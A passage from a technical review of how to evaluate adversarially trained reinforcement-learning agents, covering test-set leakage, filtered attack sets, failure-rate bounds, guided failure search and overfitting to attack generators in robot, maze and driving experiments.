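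An attack with a large budget can also be weak if its search method is poor. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that several common types of attack on observations can miss the strongest one. An attacker that plans only one step ahead keeps the agent from its best action at each step, while a stronger one gradually leads it into a trap. An adversary that moves obstacles during an episode should have the same weakness if it plans only one step ahead.

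A test with several attackers should count an environment as lost if any of them succeeds there. If three attackers each defeat the agent on 10 of 100 maps, with no overlap, the average attack success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can choose the best method for each map succeeds on 30%.

### Clean performance and changes that no attacker made

Two further tests involve no attacker, so they fall outside this order. The first compares the retrained agent's clean performance with that of the original agent and a control agent that had the same extra training without attacks.

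The second test uses natural changes, such as a heavier load or a worn floor. *UACER* (2025) reports this test and an adaptive one for simulated robots. It varies mass and friction over a set range with no adversary, then trains a dedicated adversary against the trained agent.

Robustness to attacks does not necessarily help an agent handle natural changes. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), agents trained against small, deliberate changes to their observations coped worse with natural changes than ordinary agents did. Training on altered environments may well have a different effect, but this result is still a good reason to test agents on natural changes directly.

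Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, provide evidence closer to environment attacks. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen methods of choosing terrain, then tested them on random terrain and on seven structured kinds, such as stairs, trenches and waves, that no method had used. They also tested on flat ground to check that the robots had not lost basic walking skills. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain. For one robot, two methods did about equally well on random terrain (59.0% and 60.1% solved) but differed on structured terrain (30.1% and 42.8%), which a test on random terrain alone would have missed.

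### Splitting by map and by generator run

Suppose a generator has produced 20 walls on each of 100 maps. If a developer holds out a random fifth of these 2,000 attacks, about 99 of the 100 maps will have walls in both training and test. Many test walls will be a cell or two from a training wall, so the agent can pass the test by repeating a detour it learned in training, and this leakage makes the score too high.

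The remedy is to assign each map entirely to one set, for instance 60 maps to training, 20 to validation and 20 to the final test. Runs of the generator also need to be kept whole, because all the layouts from one search run may derive from a few early ones, and all the episodes of one trained adversary share its patterns of behavior. If both maps and runs matter, the developer can keep some of each out of training and test the agent on all four combinations of old and new. A score that drops only on new maps suggests that the agent's response depends on the layout, while a drop only with new runs means the agent has probably learned patterns specific to particular runs.

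Separate runs can still produce the same attack, so the developer should also search for duplicates across the split. Exact matching misses near-duplicates, such as a mirrored map or one with a wall moved by one cell. Comparing the agent's routes often works better. If two walls make the agent fail in the same place and in the same way, they belong on the same side of the split.

The developer uses the validation set for every choice that depends on results, such as the attack strength, the share of attacked episodes and the version of the agent to keep. These choices inflate the validation score. Suppose 20 versions of an agent would each withstand 80% of attacks in the long run, and the developer tests each on its own 50 attacks. The best version will score about 90% by luck. A fresh test set brings the estimate back to about 80%, provided the developer uses it only once, after all the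 choices are final.

The same rule applies to adaptive attacks, even though they do not come from a fixed set. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on test data. If the developer changes the agent after seeing the result, the attacker must be allowed to start again with knowledge of the new version.

### Attacks kept because they beat the old agent

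If a test set contains only attacks that defeated the original agent, as in the 2018 experiment, it shows how many old failures the retrained agent has overcome but misses any new ones. Suppose the original agent fails in 300 of 1,000 attack environments. The retrained agent fails in 15 of those 300, and also in 105 of the 700 that the original agent withstood. The attack success rate against the retrained agent is 5% on the filtered test set but 12% across all 1,000 environments.

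Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *DreamTest* how large this effect can be. They took situations from the training logs of three agents and ran each agent on them again after training had finished. The result changed in 2.0% of cases for a parking car, 7.9% for a simulated humanoid and 10.0% for a car driving round a track.

Those percentages look small because most of the situations had been passes to begin with. Of the humanoid's 750 or so recorded failures, roughly 440 were now passes, so the finished agent would have passed nearly 60% of a test made up only of those failures. But 406 other situations had changed from pass to failure, and the overall failure rate had only dropped from 7.0% to 6.6%. For the car on the track, over a third of the recorded failures became passes, while the overall failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. These changes happened without any adversarial training.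 The agents had kept learning after the outcomes were logged, and some of the changes were probably due to chance.

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, repeat their tests during training because an agent whose policy is changing can start to fail in situations it used to handle. For a final test, the developer should keep every solvable attack environment, whether or not it defeated the old agent, and report separately any result that covers only the environments that did. The control agent shows how many of the old failures would have disappeared anyway.

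### Four measures that can disagree

The attack success rate is easy to understand but doesn't measure how badly the agent fails. The mean return reflects this, but many good results can offset a few disastrous ones. The worst case is closest to the objective of adversarial training, but it depends on a single environment. The mean of the worst tenth of results, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is a compromise.

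In this example, two agents each face 40 attack environments, and a return below 0.5 counts as a failure. The careful agent gets 0.6 in 38 of them and 0 in the other two. The fast agent gets 0.9 in 34 and 0.2 in the other six.

| Measure | Careful agent | Fast agent | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5% | 15% | Careful |
| Mean return | 0.57 | 0.80 | Fast |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.2 | Fast |
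| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.3 | 0.2 | Careful |

Which agent is better depends on the use. If every failure is a crash, the attack success rate matters most. If an attacker can choose the environment and a return of 0 is much worse than 0.2, the worst-case return matters most. The developer should choose the main measure before the test, because afterwards they might be tempted to pick whichever one favours the new agent.

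The worst tenth is also easy to miscalculate. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves each of 2,000 levels exactly half the time and is tested on each for four episodes. By chance, it will fail all four episodes on about 6% of the levels and succeed only once on another 25%. The worst quarter therefore appears to have a success rate of 0.19 instead of 0.5. They solve this by ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another. The same problem is more severe for the single worst case.

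In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) run the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random, solvable levels, then run it again on the levels where it did worst. In a simulated navigation task, several training methods had similar average success rates over all the levels but differed on the worst ones. An average over random levels can therefore hide differences in robustness.

### What a test without failures proves

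If an agent has a failure rate of $p$, the chance that it withstands $n$ independent attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent withstands all 35 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. With no failures in 300 attacks, this upper limit falls to about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a failure. A single failure raises the limit considerably. In the 2018 experiment, the agent on the 20-by-20 map withstood 34 of 35 unseen attacks, so its true failure rate could be as high as 13%.

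Even that assumes 35 independent trials, and 35 variants of one map are not independent, because a single change of route may get the agent past all of them. A standard correction divides the number of attacks by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attacks per map and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same map. With $\rho = 0.3$, 300 attacks spread evenly over ten maps count as about 31 independent attacks, and if the agent passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. With $\rho = 1$, they count as ten, and the limit rises to 26%. A test without failures gives no information about $\rho$, so it is safer to count each map as one trial. Testing one attack on each of 300 maps is usually better than testing 30 attacks on each of ten.

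These limits apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. They don't apply to an adaptive attacker, which searches for cases missing from the sample instead of drawing attacks at random.

Testing one agent on many attacks measures that agent precisely, but a claim about the training method needs several agents trained from different seeds. In the experiments of Gilewicz and colleagues, one method averaged 70.3% of random terrain solved on one robot, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points over five seeds, while the other thirteen methods on that robot had standard deviations of at most 2.5 points. Five agents tested on 300 attacks each are five trials of the method, not 1,500. Even if all five turn out well, the method could still produce a bad agent up to 45% of the time, by the same formula as above. Results for each seed are therefore more useful than an average.

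Random testing is impractical when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot dog that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure, and about 280,000 to see a hundred, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10%.

### Searching for failures

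Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, argue for searching for failures as well as sampling at random. They give the example of a car maker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Random testing would take at least 100 million miles to show that crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, and about 300 million to show it with 95% confidence.

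The difficulty is that a good agent fails too rarely for a search to learn from. A typical humanoid in their experiments fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for about 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore learn from weaker agents, namely earlier versions of the same agent, whose failures are already in the training log. The search works as follows:

1. Record for each training episode the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much random noise affected the actions, and whether the agent failed.
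2. Leave out the beginning of training, when the agent failed at almost everything, and train a network on the rest to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many ordinary starting conditions at random (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid) and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

In the driving task, the starting condition is the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. The humanoid starts in some standing pose and fails if it falls. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

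| Task | With failure predictor | Random testing | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 3,100 times |

The saving in time is smaller but still large. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the 70 spent training the predictor. A tester who ran only random episodes could easily have concluded that these agents never fail. Even with 300,000 random episodes, as many as were used in training, the tester would have about a 7% chance of seeing no failures from the typical humanoid.

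Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, repeating the situations in which the agent had failed during training. On the humanoid, this often found a failure much faster than random testing, with a median of 10,000 episodes. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those situations and still failed in others. The driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, a simple form of adversarial training that had made failures about 20 times rarer. Fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and the finished agents passed all of them. They still crashed on other tracks, so a list of old failures is a poor final test for a retrained agent.

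A search that concentrates on difficult cases finds many more failures than would occur in practice, so the raw count says nothing about the ordinary failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by importance sampling, which means sampling difficult cases more often and giving each a lower weight. If $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure from start $x$, they draw ordinary starts and keep each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. After $n$ episodes, with $C_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

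$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \,\frac{Z}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over ordinary starts. They prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate when the predictor is correct.

Suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, with a failure probability of 4%, and the rest have a failure probability of 0.01%. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.01, so $Z = 0.0119$, and hard poses make up 17% of the test instead of 1%. Each failure from a hard pose counts as 0.06 and each from an easy pose as 1.19. On average, the weighted failure rate equals the true rate of about 5 in 10,000.

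The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as it never assigns a probability of 0 to a start from which the agent can fail. But a poor predictor makes any single estimate unreliable. If it rates a dangerous pose as easy, the test will seldom include that pose, and most estimates will be too low. Occasionally the test will include the pose and the agent will fail, and the large weight on that failure will sharply raise the estimate.

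To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 episodes in the driving task, while random testing needed 11,000. In the humanoid task, the method needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the estimate has to account for all the ways of failing.

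The estimates also help in choosing between versions of an agent. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training, 36 never failed in the random test, so that test could not rank them. The guided test picked a version more than three times as robust as the one the random test picked. Robustness rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

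The method relies on earlier agents' failures being related to the final agent's. Adversarial training may weaken that link, since its purpose is to remove the old failures. A developer could partly compensate by including the log of the retraining itself, especially its later episodes. The method also samples only ordinary starting conditions, so it estimates how often the agent will fail in normal use, not how badly it can do against an attacker. An agent that almost never fails by accident may still be easy for an attacker to defeat.

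### Newer search methods and their baselines

Xu and colleagues build on this work with a network that learns from the training log how episodes unfold. For a proposed situation, it generates several possible episodes and predicts how likely the agent is to fail. Each method in their comparison could choose 50 situations to run. On the parking task, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures, while random testing found 0.5.

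Only new failures are counted because a search that starts from recorded failures tends to find them again. On the driving track, one such search produced 36.8 failures on average in 50 runs, but 33 of those were exact repeats, and the rest belonged to about one type of behaviour. An attack count should therefore come with the number of distinct failures.

A complicated search can need more tests than random testing to find a failure. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested agents that fail between 56 and 226 times in 100,000. On a pole-balancing task, random testing needed 492 tests on average to find the first failure, while two methods that look for low rewards needed 2,341 and 2,183. Nearly every test ended with the same full reward, so rewards could not guide the search. Lin and colleagues' method, which spreads tests out but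 tries difficult settings first, needed 63. On a task with a car in a valley, however, it needed 444, while one of the reward-guided methods needed 96. Anyone who reports that a search found no failures should show that it finds failures in fewer tests than random testing on an agent known to have them.

An agent can also pass a difficult test and fail an easier one, and Eniser and colleagues use this to find faults without knowing the best possible return. They compare pairs of situations in which any solution to the harder one also solves the easier one, such as the same situation with and without an obstacle. If the agent does worse in the easier situation in every repeated run, a better result must be possible there. This is a convenient way to show that an attack environment is solvable when no planner is available.

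*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided search methods found failures in a commercial autonomous trucking system where random testing found none.

### Questions to ask of a robustness claim

- What could the attacker change, what did it know, and how long did it search?
- Did anyone attack the retrained agent itself, or only reuse attacks on the old one?
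- Did whole maps and generator runs stay out of training, and did the developer use the test set only once?
- Did the test include solvable attacks that the old agent had withstood?
- How many independent maps or runs does the result rest on, and what failure rate could it still allow?
- How much did results vary across training seeds, and how well did an agent with the same extra training but no attacks do?
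- What happened to clean performance, to performance under natural changes, and to the worst tenth of results?

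## Overfitting to the attack generator

An agent can withstand every attack it trained on because it has learned what its attacker usually does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary sends wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south then knocks it over. It may also lose its balance in still air, because it keeps leaning north.

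### Why a single adversary teaches the robot to lean

Suppose the robot can choose among three policies, with these invented returns:

| Policy | North wind | South wind | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk cautiously | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the adversary always sends a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. Its final training return of 10 looks better than that of a cautious robot, which earns 7 in either wind. But if the wind comes from the north in a share $p$ of episodes, leaning north earns $10p$ on average and leaning south earns $10(1-p)$, so caution is the best policy when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

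Letting the adversary learn does not necessarily help. Once the robot leans north, the adversary switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back. Which way the robot leans after training depends on when training stopped.

In an equilibrium, neither side can improve by changing its own strategy. A fixed wind rules this out, because the robot would lean into the wind and the adversary would then change it. In equilibrium, the robot walks cautiously and the adversary picks the wind direction at random, choosing north between 30% and 70% of the time. Choosing at random among fixed strategies is called a mixed strategy. The robust policy doesn't need to be random, but it is the best reply only to an adversary that uses a mixed strategy.

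The usual adversary networks cannot mix in this way because they draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. A narrow curve gives a predictable wind, while a wide one gives gusts that cancel out over an episode, so the robot learns that it can ignore them. The robot needs to train against a strong wind that keeps its direction for a whole episode and may change before the next. Vinitsky and colleagues produce this by training several adversaries and picking one at random for each episode. If two of three adversaries send a north wind, leaning north earns 6.7 on average, which is already less than caution earns.

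A robot with memory might do even better by sensing the wind in its first few steps and then leaning into it. The agents in the paper had no memory, so at best they could learn to be cautious.

### Swapping the adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each motor command lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary may add or subtract up to 0.25. Strictly speaking, this is an action attack. Training works as follows:

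1. Create one, three or five adversaries with different random weights.
2. Draw one of them for each episode, all with equal probability. Its reward is the negative of the agent's.
3. Update the agent on all the episodes, and each adversary only on the episodes it took part in.

This procedure does not reward the adversaries for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and training noise to make them differ, and they expect that an agent that overfits to one adversary will be vulnerable to another.

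To check for overfitting, agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed each faced the adversaries from every run, with 20 trials per pairing. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against their own adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Judged only by their reward at the end of training, these agents would have seemed robust. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against nearly all the adversaries.

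Failing this swap test is strong evidence of overfitting, because the unfamiliar adversary obeys the same limits as the familiar one, but passing it is weaker evidence of robustness. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries from the three-adversary runs may be weaker. This is plausible, since all runs had the same total amount of training and each of the three adversaries got only about a third of it. They respond that the agents from those runs also did better under changed physics, which suggests a real improvement but doesn't measure how strong the adversaries were. A more direct check, which the published comparison doesn't include, would have been to test the agents trained with three adversaries against the adversaries from the single-adversary runs, which had already defeated agents they had never met.

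*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which studies falsified observations, gives another reason for caution about swapped adversaries. It reports that attacker settings that work against one defence often fail against others, so it tests each agent on 2,328 trained attackers of three types. Averages over so many attackers can still mislead. In one comparison, the agent with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically against some attackers, while another agent had no such failures.

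*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the same three types of attacker separately for each agent and reports the worst result across the types, which is a much harder test than a swap. But the paper also chooses which agents to report by their performance under attack, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Changed mass and friction

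Vinitsky and colleagues also tested their agents without an adversary, under changed physics. They chose training settings on a validation set that varied the mass of the torso and the friction of all surfaces. They then trained ten agents per method and ran them on eight held-out tests that changed the friction of individual body parts.

For comparison, they trained agents with domain randomization, drawing a new mass and friction for every episode from the same ranges as the validation set. These agents had therefore in effect trained on the validation set. The table gives average returns.

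| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Randomised physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
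| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Hopper agents trained with one adversary did slightly worse on the validation set than those trained with none. On the held-out tests, training with one adversary nearly doubled the return compared with training with none, and training with three more than tripled it, almost matching training with randomised physics. For the Ant, training with more than one adversary brought little or no further gain.

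The Hopper average, however, combines two very different groups of scores. On five of the eight tests, agents trained with three adversaries scored about 2,200, well above the roughly 1,600 of agents trained with randomised physics. On the other three, they scored about 600, close to the 560 of agents trained without an adversary, while agents trained with randomised physics scored about 1,700. Results within each group are nearly identical, so the eight tests probably cover only two conditions. The low scores match the tests with extra foot friction if the labels of the last two tests, which the results table lists out of order, are also swapped. On this reading, training with three adversaries prepared the Hopper very well for low foot friction but hardly at all for high friction.

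On HalfCheetah, randomised physics did worst by a wide margin, even on the conditions it had trained on. Friction in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value, and the agents became good at low friction but got much lower returns everywhere else. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, randomised physics produced the most robust agents. Maximising the average return over a range can therefore produce agents that do poorly in part of it, and the developer may not notice without checking each condition separately. A population of adversaries needs no such range, although someone still has to decide how strong the adversaries may be.

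Pinto and colleagues reported clear gains from a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the design of the attack explains the difference in results, because Pinto and colleagues applied forces at carefully chosen points on the robot's body.

### Memorised mazes

The robot in the crosswind has overfitted to one adversary's typical attacks. An agent can also overfit more crudely, by memorising the individual environments it trained on.

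Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent can memorise. They trained A3C agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in three types of grid maze, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training mazes. Their best agents reached the highest possible reward on the training mazes in every case. On new mazes, results ranged from good to very poor, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly on all three types. The training reward therefore did not show which agents had learned a general skill.

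A second experiment randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, so a good object might lose the agent points in one maze and earn them in the next. With a flipping probability of one half, there is nothing general to learn, so an agent can only do well by remembering each maze. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the maximum score. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they scored far better than an untrained agent would.

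A retraining set of a few hundred walls or traffic scenes is well within this capacity, so an agent that has stopped failing on all of them may have stored a separate detour for each one. Zhang and colleagues found that neither random starting positions nor "sticky" actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous move, reliably prevented memorisation. An agent that had memorised its mazes could still score well when tested on them with this randomness added.

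Testing on new maps from the same generator can show that an agent has memorised its training maps, as long as none of the new maps were used in any part of training. It doesn't show whether the agent has overfitted to one trained adversary, because that adversary will behave in much the same way on a new map. The swap test can detect this kind of overfitting, and an adversary trained against the finished agent can detect it more reliably.

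### Changes the generator cannot make

In a third form of overfitting, the agent is robust only to the kinds of change its generator can produce. Both of these tests can miss it, because other seeds of the same generator have the same limits. The Hopper with the sticky foot is a likely example, as are the agents that Schott and colleagues trained at one constant attack strength, which were robust mainly at that strength.

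The clearest recent figures come from *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026). It studies an agent that keeps learning after deployment by reading its own history of actions and rewards, which makes it vulnerable to false rewards. In the experiment, the agent chooses 500 times among five options with unknown average payoffs, and an attacker falsifies about 40% of the rewards the agent sees.

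A fixed attacker always shifts the reward of a given option by the same amount. A reactive attacker chooses what to falsify based on what has happened so far in the episode. The table gives the total regret over the 500 choices.

| Training | Fixed attacker | Reactive attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 61.6 | 97.9 | 12.1 |
| Against fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 | 13.8 |
| Against reactive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.3 |

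Training against fixed attackers cut the regret they caused by almost two thirds. It made little difference against reactive attackers, where regret fell from 97.9 to 88.1, well within the margin of error. Training against reactive attackers reduced regret against both kinds, but it left more regret against fixed attackers than training against fixed attackers did, and probably more without an attack too.

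A swap test would not have revealed the problem. In a shorter version of the experiment, Sasnauskas and colleagues tested the agent on fixed attackers from other seeds, including some that had trained against different algorithms, and regret stayed between 23.8 and 29.8. But when rewards were falsified by a fixed random amount, regret was about as high with adversarial training (38.7) as without it (37.2). The training had made the agent more resistant to attackers trained to do harm, but had not helped it against shifts that weren't designed to harm it.

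To find this overfitting, a developer needs attacks from a different kind of generator, preferably one that can make changes the training generator cannot. If the training attacks place walls, the test might move the goal or change how far the robot slides. If a trained adversary pushes the robot during training, the test might change the robot's mass.

### Drivers in unfamiliar traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes a broader comparison, training drivers on different sources of attack and testing all of them on the same five kinds of traffic. Its own generator, ADV-0, picks paths for another car that lower the driver's estimated return, and adjusts the model that proposes these paths as the driver improves. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five seeds each. None of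 the drivers had trained on attacks by SAGE, another generator.

| Training | Recorded traffic | Rule-based | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0, path model fixed | 16.7% | 23.9% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| ADV-0, path model updated | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

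The crash rates barely support the paper's interpretation of these results, which is that the older methods do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. Drivers trained on rule-based attacks crashed more often in rule-based traffic than drivers trained with CAT did. They also improved more against CAT's attacks (by 5.7 percentage points) than against their own (3.1 points). CAT-trained drivers improved most against CAT, but only by 5.5 points, compared with 3.2 to 4.9 points against the other generators. Standard deviations were typically two to four points, so none of these differences shows much specialisation.

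One reason may be that the generators are closely related. CAT and ADV-0 both choose among paths that a traffic forecasting model proposes, so attacks from one are fairly similar to those that a driver trained on the other has seen. More importantly, ADV-0 produced the safest drivers in all five tests, including the one with SAGE.

The paper also tests two of these groups of drivers against both versions of ADV-0. When the test adversary had an updated path model, drivers trained with the fixed model lost 4.9% of their reward, and those trained with the updated model lost 2.5%. Updating the attacks therefore seems to help modestly.

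Dangerous situations from recorded traffic can be used to test drivers without an attack generator. In such situations, with surrounding cars that reacted to the driver, drivers trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for drivers trained without attacks. Drivers trained on rule-based attacks had fewer near misses (74%) than those trained with CAT (83%), although CAT's drivers had crashed less often in three of the four kinds of attacked or recorded traffic where the two differed by more than rounding. A ranking based on generated attacks may therefore not hold for the situations that people cause on real roads.

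### Making the training attacks more varied

Training against a population of adversaries is the most direct remedy for overfitting to one. The evidence for it comes mainly from the swap test and the Hopper. On the Hopper, held-out return rose up to three adversaries and then tended to decline, so adding adversaries does not always help. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that larger populations contain poorly trained adversaries, because each gets a smaller share of the training. *DiffFP* (2025) lists similar limits for population methods in general, including extra computation and sensitivity to how the developer tunes the adversaries.

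The adversaries in a population may also be weak or all alike. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains walking humanoid robots, points out that an adversary whose reward is just the negative of the agent's may not keep getting stronger, in which case the agent overfits to a weak opponent. It instead gives the adversary a separate reward for causing safety failures such as falls. A developer can check a population by letting each adversary attack an agent that has had no adversarial training. If some adversaries do no harm, or all of them make the agent fail in the same way, the population provides fewer distinct, effective attacks than its size suggests.

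A population of adversaries of a single type still leaves out the changes that type cannot make, so the developer also needs several kinds of generator. *Beyond Specialization* tested its agents only on the four kinds of map used in training. It would be more informative to train on three generators and test on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. The final agent can then train on all four.

Varying the original environment mainly prevents memorisation. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents performed better on new mazes when they had trained on more mazes. Varying the starting states also helped agents in Overcooked. Such variation takes few resources, and it makes sense to begin with it. However, random variation will seldom produce the rare combinations that an attacker would look for.

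### Searching for one worst case after another

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, replace the contest between agent and adversary with a series of ordinary training runs:

1. Train an agent in one environment and keep its estimates of how much each action is worth.
2. Search the permitted environments for the one where the current policy does worst.
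3. Train another agent in that environment and keep its estimates too.
4. Combine the estimates by taking the lowest value of each action across the environments found so far. The new policy chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds nothing worse than the estimates already predict.

In symbols, if $Q_j(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for an agent trained in environment $j$, the combined policy chooses

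$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \min_j Q_j(s,a)$$

In the crosswind example, the first agent trains in a north wind and learns to lean north. The search finds the south wind, and a second agent learns to lean south. Leaning either way has a lowest value of 0, while walking cautiously has a lowest value of 7, so the combined policy walks cautiously, even though neither agent would. Because the old estimates stay in the comparison, the policy can't go back and forth between the two leans.

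The combination can be too optimistic over longer episodes because each estimate assumes that the agent will go on to act optimally for that particular environment. The method may also stop too early if the search misses the true worst case.

Zouitine and colleagues tested it on eleven robot tasks with varying mass, friction and in some cases a third property. They scored each method by its result in the worst combination of these properties, on a scale where ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, an earlier robust method, gets 1. Their method averaged 1.88 with an evolutionary search and 2.04 with a search over a grid of settings. Two Hopper tasks with scores between 4.6 and 6.5 account for much of these high averages, and the medians are about 1.1 and 1.2. The method scored below 0.5 on the two Ant tasks.

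Randomised physics averaged 0.7, and Pinto and colleagues' single-adversary method averaged about 0. This agrees with the finding that one adversary doesn't reliably help. But the comparison is uneven, because their adversary applies forces, while the test changed mass and friction, which the other methods had trained on. The grid version may even have trained on some of the test settings. The results therefore show how well the search covers a known set of changes, and give little evidence about changes outside it.

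### Keeping several policies

A developer can keep several policies and choose among them after deployment, instead of looking for one that is good enough against every attack. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents with falsified observations. During training, it builds a small set of policies, adding one only if it does better against some attacker than any mixture of those already in the set. After deployment, the agent draws a policy for each episode and gradually favours those that have earned more reward.

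For the robot in the crosswind, the set would contain all three policies. If the wind kept coming from the north, the robot would soon lean north most of the time and earn close to 10 instead of 7.

Liu and colleagues give a guarantee for this. With $K$ policies and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, each step earning at most 1, the average shortfall per episode compared with the best single policy in the set is at most

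$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}}$$

With five policies, this bound falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 3,200 episodes. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but it still has to learn by failing. The approach suits lasting disturbances, such as a worn joint or a steady wind, but is of little use when a single successful attack does the damage.

### Training without an adversary

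If no adversary takes part in training, the agent can't learn one's habits. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, give the agent a second critic, which estimates the return under the most harmful disturbance $\delta$ of each future action, up to a size $\varepsilon$:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Bigr]$$

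$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The agent then trains on a weighted combination of this critic and the ordinary one.

Nie and colleagues tested their trained agents with undisturbed actions and under four kinds of disturbance. With undisturbed actions, their Ant agent scored 6,228, compared with 5,548 after ordinary training. Under the strongest disturbance, it scored 2,853, compared with 719. The HalfCheetah score rose from 9,745 to 12,088 with undisturbed actions, but only from 2,941 to 3,228 under the strongest disturbance.

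Agents trained alongside a learned adversary scored only 705 on Ant and 1,461 on HalfCheetah, even without disturbances. These scores suggest that training largely failed, so they are a poor measure of what adversarial training can do when it works. The strongest disturbance in the test also came from the same kind of critic that the new method uses, though it was trained afresh for each agent. The method avoids fitting the agent to a particular adversary, but it still prepares the agent for only one family of changes.

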